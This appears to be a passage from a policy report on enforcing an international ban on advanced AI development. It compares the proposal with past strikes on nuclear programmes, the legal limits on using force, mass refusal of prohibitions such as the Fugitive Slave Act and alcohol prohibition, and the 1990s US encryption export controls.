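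**Escalation.** The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack. Wildeford and Delaney therefore doubt that China would dare to attack an American AI project, even to avoid being dominated. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that rational states would escalate anyway without cooperation, and that agreed steps at least reduce the chance of a sudden war.

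A treaty would supply some of what the critics find missing. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is much clearer than one based on autonomous research, inspectors would improve visibility, and members would agree in advance that attacks meeting the treaty's conditions are not "provocative acts". But the limit is far below the point of danger. In the version published with If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, anyone who trains above the limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Running about 290 chips for 100 days could therefore give another country legal grounds under the treaty to attack. The public would be hard to persuade that bombing was a proportionate response to a model no better than those already on sale.

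Mueller and Mazarr, who co-wrote the RAND commentary, would rather remove the motive for attacking. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to deter an attack. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and reassurance alongside resilience. These ideas might prevent a war over AI, but a resilient industry is harder to shut down, which would make a ban harder to enforce by force.

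### What happened when states attacked nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that Israel believed would produce plutonium for bombs. The raid took minutes, and Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. For years, many people cited the raid as proof that a single strike can end a weapons programme.

*Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, draws on Iraqi sources and comes to a different conclusion. Before the raid, some Iraqi leaders and scientists were interested in a nuclear weapon, but Iraq had no organised programme to build one. The raid led Saddam Hussein to start a programme in secret. It also forced his scientists onto a slower technical route, uranium enrichment, so the effect was mixed. But within ten years Iraq was close to being able to build a nuclear weapon, and inspectors had missed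 the work.

The result was different in 2007, when Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building. Syria is not known to have started again, but its programme was much weaker and apparently depended on North Korean help, and civil war broke out four years later.

Stuxnet is the best-known case of sabotage by computer program. The United States and Israel reportedly wrote it to make Iranian centrifuges destroy themselves, and it broke many of them in about 2010. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet damaged 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran replaced them and went on enriching. A similar attack on AI chips would have to work on more varied equipment run by many different operators, who could switch off the power when they noticed the attack.

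Sanctions may fail to stop a determined state, as they did with North Korea. It announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Security Council imposed sanctions within a week and tightened them repeatedly, but North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017. Nobody attacked it, partly because its artillery could do terrible damage to Seoul, the South Korean capital, even without nuclear weapons. A country that defied an AI ban might likewise be safe from attack if it could threaten similar damage.

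The strikes on Iran are the most recent test. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later, using its heaviest conventional bombs on the underground plant at Fordow. The Pentagon estimated that the attacks had set the programme back by up to two years. But before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which was close to weapons grade and enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Afterwards Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and kept inspectors away from the bombed sites, so they could not check where the uranium was. UN sanctions came back into force in September. When the United States and Israel began a second, larger bombing campaign in February 2026, the agency had still not been able to account for the uranium.

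Using force in Iraq also left the attackers with less information. American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days in December 1998 because it had obstructed weapons inspectors. The inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. If a coalition enforcing an AI ban bombed a declared data centre, it could expect its inspectors to lose access to all the country's other declared data centres, just when the country had most reason to hide its remaining chips.

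An AI programme is easier to destroy than a nuclear one in one respect, though, because its hardware is harder to replace. Iran made its own centrifuges, but very few countries can make advanced AI chips. A strike could stop a training run within hours, and if the coalition controlled the chip supply, the country could not replace the chips it lost for years. The researchers would survive, however, and so would any copy of the model kept elsewhere. If the model was already dangerous, a handful of hidden chips would be enough to run it.

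### Is it legal to use force?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. Bombing a data centre would plainly be a use of force. Most lawyers who have studied the question think a cyberattack that physically destroyed equipment would be one too. It is less clear whether a cyberattack that only corrupted a training run would count. Publicly promising to bomb a rival's data centres might also violate the article, as a threat of force.

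One of the two generally accepted exceptions is authorisation by the Security Council, which can order sanctions or military action when it finds a threat to peace. This needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. A smaller country with the support of one of the five may therefore avoid these measures. In 2022 Russia and China vetoed new sanctions on North Korea over its missile tests, and in 2024 Russia ended the work of the experts who monitored existing sanctions.

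The other exception is self-defence. Article 51 of the Charter preserves this right "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also strike first when an attack is about to happen. The usual test comes from Daniel Webster, an American secretary of state, who wrote in the 1840s that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Few lawyers accept a right to attack a country merely because it might become dangerous in a few years.

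The MIRI draft invokes Article 51 and goes further, stating that "self-defense may require pre-emptive actions to prevent the development of ASI". Its supporters could argue that Webster's test does not fit a technology that might leave no later chance to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and that sabotage is therefore defensive. But training a model is not an armed attack as states have understood the term, and states could use the same reasoning to justify bombing almost any powerful new technology.

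Israel called the Osirak raid self-defence too, and the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned it. In 2025 the United States told the Council that it had bombed Iran in collective self-defence with Israel. The Council did not condemn that attack, but an American veto would have blocked any condemnation, so the Council's silence is poor evidence that the law has changed.

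States that joined the treaty would agree in advance to let others attack them under certain conditions. Lawyers would dispute whether a country can give such open-ended consent, and the UN Charter overrides any treaty that conflicts with it. Consent could not justify attacking states outside the treaty, because they would not have given it.

The draft requires Protective Actions to be "necessary and proportionate", a last resort, and aimed only at AI development. The attacker may not seize territory or overthrow the government, and it must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. However, any member with "credible evidence" may attack on its own judgment, and the Executive Council reviews the decision only afterwards. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. A coalition enforcing the AI ban could make a similar mistake, and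 evidence about what a cluster of chips is computing may be weaker than evidence about a weapons factory.

### What if the United States or China breaks the ban?

All these tools work best against a country that depends on others for chips, trade and protection. The MIRI draft relies on the United States and China to pressure such countries to comply, but either of those two could resist most of what the rest of the world might do to it.

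The United States or China could veto any action by the Security Council. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes, but not from votes on sanctions or force. Under the MIRI draft, either country could also block an inspection of its own territory. The version published with the book has a council of fifteen that decides by majority, so it could order an inspection of American or Chinese territory. Its members would still have no safe way to punish a nuclear power that turned the inspectors away.

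Sanctions would hurt both sides. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. The two governments agreed to a truce within months. If China were denied chips, it could make most of the replacements itself, though they would be worse and there would be fewer of them. The United States designs the leading chips and could put pressure on the allies who manufacture them.

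A superpower could also leave legally. Article XV allows a country to withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. During that year it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and afterwards it "remains subject to Protective Actions". If it instead kept a million H100-equivalents, it could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month, well within the notice period.

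The only country that could stop the United States or China by force is the other one, and it would risk nuclear war by trying. Between these two, the last resort for enforcing the treaty is much the same as MAIM, but with better information and a clearer limit on AI development.

Scher and colleagues mention some ways to avoid depending on missiles. Two rival countries could each have a switch that permanently disabled the other's chips. Chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, so that the others could stop them by withholding it. Or the rivals could keep their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize them after a violation. All three would be quicker and safer than an airstrike. But each government would have to give a rival the power to shut down computers its economy depended on, which the rival might use in an unrelated dispute,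 and trust that the rival's engineers had not found a way around the controls.

The United States and the Soviet Union kept to some of their nuclear arms limits for years, although neither could punish the other for breaking them. Each complied largely because breaking the limits would have freed the other to build more weapons. An AI agreement between the United States and China could rest on the same fear of a renewed race, as long as each government still believed that a race would leave it worse off.

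## What happened when large numbers of people refused a prohibition?

Even if governments agreed on an AI ban and kept to it, they would still need their citizens to obey it. Some older prohibitions met mass refusal, in which so many people disobey, for whatever reason, that routine punishment becomes impractical. In the 1850s many people in the northern United States resisted a law requiring the return of escaped slaves. In the 1920s Americans kept drinking after a constitutional amendment banned the alcohol trade, and in 1930 Indians broke the British salt laws. A fair comparison must also include prohibitions that most people seem to have obeyed, such as Australia's 1996 gun ban and the bans on smoking indoors.

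### The Fugitive Slave Act, 1850–1864

In September 1850 Congress made the federal government responsible for sending back people who had escaped slavery and reached the northern states. Federal commissioners, mostly part-time officials with private law practices, could order a return after a short hearing at which the accused could not testify. A commissioner earned $10 for sending someone back and $5 for releasing them (Pinsker 2018, *After 1850*). Anyone who helped a runaway risked six months in prison and a $1,000 fine.

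For decades historians relied on Stanley Campbell's count of federal cases, in which commissioners sent back 82 per cent of the people brought before them. Campbell concluded that officials had enforced the law faithfully. Wingert (2023), in *Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860*, re-examined newspapers and court files and found that Campbell had counted some cases twice and mistaken some kidnappings for official returns. By Wingert's count, federal authorities captured 135 people between 1850 and 1860 and returned 107 of them (79 per cent) to slavery.

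The two rates are almost the same, but they leave out everyone the authorities never caught. Wingert cites estimates that 1,000 to 3,000 people escaped each year, or 10,000 to 30,000 over the decade. The 107 official returns are at most about 1 per cent of that. Slaveholders also seized people without a hearing, so the number forced back was higher. Pinsker allows for these seizures and still thinks runaways who reached the North were at least ten times more likely to stay free than to be caught.

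Much of the resistance was legal. Committees led by black Northerners watched the federal offices and sent for lawyers when they saw an arrest. At least two thirds of the accused had a lawyer, although the Act did not provide for one. The lawyers asked for delays, questioned the paperwork and called witnesses. They rarely won, but they made returns expensive. One Virginian spent $1,450 to recover two people in Pennsylvania and then sold them for $1,500. At least eighteen slaveholders or their agents faced charges such as kidnapping in northern courts. Wingert argues that many others decided not to come north.

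The government also struggled to find people willing to enforce the law. Senator James Mason of Virginia, who introduced the bill, had wanted one to three commissioners in every northern county, but only about forty handled fugitive cases in the decade. When two Kentuckians asked Phineas Wilcox, the commissioner in Columbus, Ohio, for help, he locked his office and galloped out of town, and he later resigned. Four commissioners ordered half of all returns. One of them, Richard McAllister of Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, sent back fifteen people in under three years. His neighbours shunned him, his law practice failed, someone set fire to his house, and he gave up the post.

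Some Northerners used force. In 1851 they freed six people from federal custody in Boston, in Syracuse and near Christiana, Pennsylvania, where a slaveholder died in the fighting. According to Pinsker, prosecutors charged nearly 75 people, 38 of them with treason, and convicted one. Campbell counted nineteen successful rescues between 1850 and 1861, while the historian Lois Horton found more than eighty well-publicised rescues and attempts. Mainwaring, reviewing Robert Churchill's *The Underground Railroad and the Geography of Violence in Antebellum America*, reports that rescues in Churchill's database almost tripled after 1857.

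Juries seldom convicted the helpers. Wingert found roughly eleven convictions for the decade, most of which led to ten to thirty days in jail. An Indiana jury agreed to convict Benjamin Waterhouse only if the court cancelled his $50 fine and let him serve a one-hour sentence in the courtroom. A few people did pay heavily, including Rush Sloane, an Ohio lawyer who owed more than $3,000 in damages and costs after three people escaped their claimant.

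The federal government sent troops in some of the early cases, but it could not do so everywhere. After a crowd drove a federal officer out of Worcester, Massachusetts, in 1854, the local federal prosecutor asked for reinforcements and got none. In 1857 Ohio officials jailed federal officers who had arrested residents for helping the runaway Addison White. President Buchanan and Ohio's governor agreed to release both the officers and the residents, and White's neighbours bought his freedom.

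Congress repealed the Fugitive Slave Act in June 1864, during the Civil War. By then resistance had made the law nearly useless in much of the North, though commissioners in Cincinnati, across the river from Kentucky, had kept sending people back until the end of the 1850s. Wingert argues that the failure of enforcement also helped cause the war. Slaveholders largely controlled the federal government, yet they saw that it could not make hostile communities cooperate. Georgia's secession convention complained of this. Northern refusal freed a great many people, but it did not persuade the South to give up the law.

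### Alcohol prohibition, 1920–1933

The Eighteenth Amendment, which took effect in January 1920, banned the manufacture, sale and transport of "intoxicating liquors" in the United States. It did not ban buying or drinking them, so the customers of an illegal bar had much less to fear than its owner. Aaron and Musto (1981), in *Alcohol and Public Policy*, describe further gaps in the Volstead Act, which set out the details of the ban. Agents needed evidence that someone was selling alcohol before they could get a warrant to search for it, and families could make fruit juice at home. Grape growers sold blocks of concentrate with a warning not to leave the dissolved juice in a cupboard for twenty days, because it would turn into wine.

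Most of the refusal during Prohibition was covert evasion, meaning that people broke the law secretly, usually for profit. Bootleggers ran small stills in apartments and bought industrial alcohol through sham perfume companies. Drinking was less secretive. Levine and Reinarman write in *From Prohibition to Regulation* that Americans violated the law openly and on a massive scale, and that alcohol was easy to find in most of the country.

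The federal government started with 1,500 Prohibition agents, paid an average of $1,500 a year. They were political appointees with little training, and in 1921 the authorities dismissed a hundred in New York at one time for misconduct. The National Commission on Law Observance and Enforcement's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) described conspiracy cases that sometimes involved the police and prosecutors of whole communities. Federal agents had still made more than half a million arrests by 1929, according to the magazine American Heritage. That year Congress raised the maximum prison term for a first offence of making or selling liquor from six months to five years.

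Nobody kept records of how much Americans drank during Prohibition, since the trade was illegal. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), Miron and Zwiebel estimated it from four measures that tend to rise and fall with drinking: deaths from cirrhosis, deaths from alcoholism, admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. They used official sales figures from before and after Prohibition to work out how each measure varied with consumption, then applied the same relationship to the Prohibition years.

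"Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition" (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates that drinking in the United States fell at first to about 30 per cent of its earlier level. Within several years it had risen to 60 or 70 per cent. It hardly changed immediately after repeal, and took about another decade to return to its level before Prohibition.

Each of the four measures can mislead. Cirrhosis takes years to develop, so deaths may lag well behind a rise in drinking. Arrests depend on how strict the police are. Bootleg liquor was sometimes poisonous, and if it killed more people per bottle than legal liquor, death counts would overstate consumption. Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka (2020) provide some evidence of such poisoning in *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*. They found that when cities allowed alcohol again, deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6 per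 cent, though that category includes much besides poisonings.

It is also hard to say how much of the fall Prohibition caused. Many states had banned alcohol before 1920, and the federal government had restricted brewing and distilling during the First World War, so drinking was already declining. Dills and Miron compared states in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* and concluded that the constitutional ban reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20 per cent. Miron had earlier found only a modest effect, in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (1999), and thought that the ban might even have increased drinking. However, Blocker argues in *Did prohibition really work?* (2006) that the usual view of Prohibition as a failure has a weak historical basis, and Aaron and Musto see little remaining dispute that Americans drank less.

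Higher prices probably explain part of the decline in drinking. By 1928 beer cost six times as much as in 1916, at 80 cents a quart, and gin cost five times as much. Aaron and Musto report that working-class drinking fell the most, perhaps by half. Wealthier people could afford to keep drinking, and some had filled their cellars during the one-year grace period before the ban began.

A lawful campaign ended Prohibition, and widespread evasion helped the campaign by making the ban look futile. The industrialist Pierre du Pont and other rich businessmen backed the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, and du Pont told them that repeal would reduce their income taxes. The Depression then made the jobs and tax revenue from legal alcohol much more attractive. Congress legalised weak beer in the spring of 1933, and the states completed repeal that December.

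### The Indian salt campaign, 1930–1931

Under British rule, it was an offence for Indians to make salt without a licence, even by boiling seawater for their own kitchens, and they paid a tax on the salt they bought. The tax was small, but it fell on everyone, including people too poor to pay any other tax.

Mohandas Gandhi chose this law as the target for a campaign of civil disobedience, a public and conscientious breach of law meant to change a law or policy, in his case British rule itself. He wrote to the viceroy, Lord Irwin, to tell him the plan. On 12 March 1930 he left his ashram near Ahmedabad with 78 followers and walked about 240 miles to the coast at Dandi, where he picked up natural salt on 6 April. People all over India then began to make, sell and buy illegal salt. They also boycotted foreign cloth, picketed liquor shops and in some districts refused to pay land tax.

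Irwin did not arrest Gandhi at first, because doing so would have won the campaign more support. But each day that Gandhi stayed free made the law look weaker, and the police arrested him on 5 May. The authorities jailed about 60,000 people in the campaign by the usual estimate, though the Indian National Congress, the party leading it, claimed around 90,000. Both figures include people jailed for offences other than breaking the salt law.

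The government also used violence. In April troops fired on crowds in Peshawar, killing about thirty people by the official count and far more by Indian accounts. Some soldiers of the Royal Garhwal Rifles refused to act against the crowds, and courts martial sent them to prison. On 21 May, at the Dharasana salt works, police with steel-tipped clubs beat rows of marchers who did not raise their arms to protect themselves. Webb Miller, an American reporter, counted 320 injured at a makeshift hospital, and newspapers around the world printed his account.

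Irwin released Gandhi in January 1931, and the two men signed a pact on 5 March. Congress agreed to suspend the campaign and attend a conference in London on India's constitution. The government agreed to withdraw its emergency decrees, release prisoners not convicted of violence, and return confiscated property it had not already sold. People living where salt occurred naturally could now collect or make it for their own use and sell it within their villages.

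This was a limited concession. The pact did not promise independence, Irwin refused an inquiry into police conduct, and the government kept its salt monopoly and the salt tax, which lasted until 1947, the year of independence. The London conference failed, and by January 1932 Gandhi was back in prison. The government suppressed the renewed campaign with tens of thousands more arrests. The campaign's larger achievement was probably political, because millions of Indians had seen the viceroy negotiate with Gandhi almost as an equal.

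### How often do resistance campaigns succeed?

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated goal within about a year of its peak and had clearly contributed to the result. By this standard, 53 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 per cent of the violent ones. They attribute the difference largely to participation. More people can join a march or a strike than a guerrilla army, and a large, varied movement is more likely to include relatives and friends of the police and soldiers sent to stop it.

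People may choose peaceful methods where the government already looks weak and take up arms where protest seems hopeless, so Chenoweth and Stephan's comparison may reflect these circumstances rather than the methods themselves. The advantage of peaceful methods remained after they adjusted for factors such as the type of regime and the strength of the state, but such adjustments cannot capture everything that organisers know about their own government.

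Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign in the data had failed if at least 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Activists took this up as the "3.5 per cent rule". In 2020 Chenoweth reassessed it using data from 1945 to 2014, and found that 16 of the 18 campaigns that passed the threshold had succeeded. The two exceptions were an armed revolt in Brunei in 1962 and the uprising in Bahrain that began in 2011. The Bahraini uprising drew more than 6 per cent of the population, but the government crushed it with Saudi help. Chenoweth described the figure as a rule of thumb about past campaigns. Many movements have won with far fewer people, and one that set out to reach 3.5 per cent might not get the same result, because the earlier crowds partly reflected support the movements already had.

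Nonviolent campaigns have also become less likely to succeed. Chenoweth reported in 2020 that about 65 per cent had succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34 per cent since 2010. Violent campaigns did worse, at about 8 per cent. Recent movements have been smaller, with peak participation averaging 1.3 per cent of the population, compared with 2.7 per cent in the 1990s. Chenoweth also thinks that they rely too much on street protests organised online, and that governments have learned to divide and outlast them.

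These studies cover attempts to bring down a government, end an occupation or break away from a state, not resistance to single laws. The salt campaign counts only as part of the Indian independence movement, and Americans who drank during Prohibition would not count because they were not trying to overthrow the government. A government can drop one law and stay in power, so it might give way to a smaller movement. But it can also wait for interest to fade, as governments often do with unpopular taxes. The 3.5 per cent figure therefore does not show how many people it would take to defeat a prohibition.

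### Two bans that most people obeyed

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks Australia's federal and state governments had agreed to ban most owners from having semi-automatic rifles and semi-automatic or pump-action shotguns. Owners of other guns would need a licence, a genuine reason such as farming or sport, and registration for each gun. Most of the public supported the ban, but it was unpopular with many shooters, and the prime minister, John Howard, wore a bulletproof vest to address one hostile crowd.

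The Australian government bought the banned guns at roughly market prices. By the end of September 1997, owners had handed in about 640,000 guns and received a little over A$300 million, which the government raised through a temporary increase in a health levy. Researchers often estimate that this removed about a fifth of the country's guns.

It is much harder to say what share of the banned guns owners handed in, because several states had never registered rifles and shotguns. Compliance would have been 80 per cent if Australians owned 800,000 banned guns, but only 40 per cent if they owned 1.6 million. In 2016 the Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission estimated that the country had at least 250,000 illegal rifles and shotguns, which allows a rough check. If all of these were banned guns that owners had kept since 1996, compliance would have been about 72 per cent. Some were surely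 of types that owners could have kept legally by registering them, which would raise the figure, but the commission may also have missed hidden guns. In another amnesty in 2017, people handed in about 57,000 guns.

In March 2004 Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in virtually all indoor workplaces, including pubs. Many publicans had predicted that customers would ignore the law. After a year, Ireland's Office of Tobacco Control reported that 94 per cent of the workplaces inspected were complying. England introduced a similar ban in July 2007, and its inspectors soon reported compliance of about 98 per cent.

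Air measurements test compliance better than inspections do, because a landlord who lets regulars smoke after midnight may still pass an inspection. Patrick Goodman and colleagues sampled the air in 42 Dublin pubs before the smoking ban and again a year later, and fine-particle pollution had fallen by 83 per cent. That would be very hard to explain if large numbers of people had kept smoking inside.

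The same kind of law worked much less well in Greece. The government banned smoking in enclosed public places in 2010 after weaker rules had failed, but people kept smoking in many bars for most of the decade. Inspections were rare, and owners feared losing customers to bars that ignored the ban. Compliance improved after a new government began seriously enforcing it in late 2019.

### Where the five cases differ

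| Prohibition | People needed to break it | Visibility of the breach | Demand | Cost of enforcement | Perceived justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugitive Slave Act | One runaway, often with a few helpers | Escapes secret; hearings and rescues public | Freedom, for which nothing could substitute | Sometimes nearly the price of the person returned | Hated in much of the North, demanded in the South |
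| Alcohol | One person at home; a network to supply a city | Production hidden, drinking often open | Strong and habitual | High, with many arrests and much bribery | Popular at first, unpopular later |
| Salt | One | Deliberately public | Everyone needed salt, but could buy it legally | Low for each arrest, high for 60,000 | Many Indians saw it as part of an unjust regime |
| Australian guns | One owner who kept quiet | Low: a gun can stay in a cupboard | Moderate; other guns stayed legal | About A$300 million in compensation | Wide support, with strong opposition among shooters |
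| Indoor smoking | One smoker and a tolerant landlord | Obvious to everyone in the room | Strong, but smokers could go outside | Low once customers and staff expected it | Wide support |

Five cases, picked partly for their contrasts, are too few to establish which of these features matters most, but they do count against some simple explanations. For instance, an easily visible breach did not always favour the authorities; it helped whichever side the witnesses preferred. In Irish pubs it helped the authorities, because any customer could object to a lit cigarette. In India the salt-makers wanted to be seen, and the police made the government look worse each time they acted. In the northern states, a public arrest gave the neighbours time to find a lawyer or gather a crowd.

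The number of people needed to break the law explains little here, since one person could break any of the five laws. It matters more how many breaches can occur before a law fails in its purpose. If one pub in twenty still allows smoking, almost all bar workers breathe cleaner air, and a country that drinks a third less benefits even if the law looks ridiculous. The Australian ban could also do some good even if many guns stayed hidden. But a prohibition meant to prevent a single disastrous act could fail even with 98 per cent compliance.

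People who still wanted what a law prohibited did not refuse in large numbers when they had an acceptable alternative. Irish smokers could step outside, and Australian farmers could use the money they received for their semi-automatics to buy bolt-action rifles. American drinkers had no legal source of full-strength beer, and people escaping slavery had no acceptable substitute for freedom. India's salt protests were an exception. Indians could easily have gone on buying salt legally, but they broke the salt law to challenge the government that had made it.

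Enforcement was easiest where a few identifiable people had something to lose. Inspectors enforcing Ireland's smoking ban could concentrate on pub owners, who faced fines of up to €3,000, and leave the owners to deal with smokers. The Fugitive Slave Act relied on commissioners and jurors, whose neighbours often wanted them to refuse to enforce it. Prohibition agents had to pursue thousands of small producers, many of whom could afford to pay an agent more than the government did.

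People can change their minds about whether a law is just after it takes effect. By 1916 voters in seventeen American states had approved alcohol prohibition in referendums, and the national ban that followed was stricter than most of those state laws. In 1933 voters in most states chose delegates who promised to end it. In Ireland, opinion moved in favour of the ban on smoking in pubs. A year after it began, 93 per cent of people surveyed said it was a good idea.

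## What happened when governments banned code and technical knowledge?

Alcohol, salt and guns are physical goods, so police can seize them. An AI ban would also cover software, trained models and research findings, which people can copy at almost no cost. The United States tried to control something similar in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of encryption software, but it dropped most of those restrictions by 2000.

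### The encryption dispute, 1991–2000

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The US government put strong encryption on its list of munitions, alongside tanks and missiles, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Officials feared that if strong encryption spread, American intelligence agencies would no longer be able to read the messages of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers.

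Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, but for mass-market software sold abroad, the government readily approved only weak encryption, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2^40) possible values. In January 1997, a graduate student used a network of about 250 computers to search these values and found a key in three and a half hours. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values, which is too many to search this way.

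In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave anyone with a personal computer strong encryption. A Senate bill had alarmed him by urging communications companies to make sure the government could read their customers' messages. Other people posted PGP on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. In 1993 the Customs Service began investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why.

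While the investigation was under way, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book. Source code is the text of a program that people write and read, and a computer has to translate it into object code, a string of ones and zeros, before running it. The government did not stop the book from going abroad, and its 1996 rules expressly exempted printed source code but still required a licence for the same text on a disk. In 1997 the company that then owned PGP printed a later version in books totalling thousands of pages. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the scanning errors and released a working program without breaking American law.

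Three Americans challenged the rules in court. One of them, Phil Karn, had asked to export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the source code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book but refused the disk. According to Camp's *Code as Speech*, Karn lost his first case, and an appeals court sent it back for another hearing because the rules had changed.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish his academic paper about it, its source code or even his instructions in English. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him two to one. It found that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as economists use graphs. The government argued that it was regulating only what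 the code could make a computer do. The majority replied that expression does not lose its constitutional protection just because it also has a function.

The licensing system was therefore a prior restraint (a restriction before publication), which American courts treat with great suspicion. It also lacked the usual safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline. A rejected applicant could not appeal to a court. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) noted that about the only way for an exporter to get a judge to review such a decision was to claim a constitutional right.

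Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a licence for an electronic version if it contained the restricted code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects source code. It added that judges should consider what the code does when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. National security could justify restrictions, but the government had to show that the harms were real rather than conjectural.

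By then the government had largely given in. In September 1999 the White House announced that it would relax the rules, and the new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could sell ordinary encryption products of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review. People could post publicly available encryption source code online if they notified the government.

### Defiance, lawsuits and commercial pressure

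PGP made strong encryption available to people who went looking for it, and printing its code in books that could be scanned abroad made the US export rules look absurd. But large companies obeyed. Netscape offered a strong version of its browser to Americans and a weak one to foreigners. In 2015, after the rules requiring weakened encryption had ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted it and that attackers could exploit this.

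**Lawsuits.** Bernstein's victory is famous but had limited legal force. The trial court's order in his favour was on hold during the appeal, and the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place because the government changed the rules. Junger won three months after the change. The lawsuits probably did most to secure the exemption for published source code, which the plaintiffs wanted but which mattered less to companies selling finished products.

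**Commercial pressure** was probably decisive. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American software companies were losing customers to foreign competitors that could supply it. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999. That year more than half the members of the House of Representatives sponsored a bill to relax the export controls. The government had offered easier exports to companies that built in a way for the authorities to recover encryption keys, but few customers wanted such products.

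The three pressures built up at the same time, so nobody can say how long the controls would have lasted if one of them had been absent.

### A bomb design, a DVD program and printable guns

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked out the design from public sources and interviews, without access to secret documents. But the Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, a doctrine known as "born secret". A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, reasoning that free speech would not survive a nuclear war.

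The order lasted about six months. Then a newspaper in Madison printed a letter describing much the same design, the government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American courts might treat AI restrictions, point out that no higher court ruled on the judge's order, so other courts need not follow it. The government failed to keep the design secret, but Morland's readers still had no plutonium, and no private group is known to have built a hydrogen bomb since.

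The second case concerned DeCSS, a program released in 1999 that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. Film studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, for posting it online. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court in New York agreed that programmers can communicate through code, but upheld an order against posting DeCSS or linking to it because the law targeted the program's ability to unlock DVDs, not any idea it expressed. Protesters printed the code on T-shirts and turned it into a poem, and anyone who wanted the code could find it. The law worked better against businesses. The company 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software in shops, lost a similar case in 2004 and closed that year.

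The dispute over printable guns is still in court. In 2013 a Texas company, Defense Distributed, posted files for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. The State Department told it to remove them, citing the munitions rules it had once applied to encryption. The company sued, and the parties settled in 2018 before the courts resolved the free-speech question, according to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). That year New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who is not a licensed gun manufacturer.

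On 12 February 2026, the company lost its challenge to that law. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment can cover code, but does not cover "purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use, or intent". The judges observed that robbing a bank may be an excellent way to teach bank robbery, but that does not make it speech. The court said judges should consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates.

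The judges dismissed the case because the company had said too little about its files and had turned down a chance to say more. They did not decide whether gun files are speech, so both sides of the wider debate could find something to like. *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier* (2026), from the gun control group Everytown Law, welcomed the ruling. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) said the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code.

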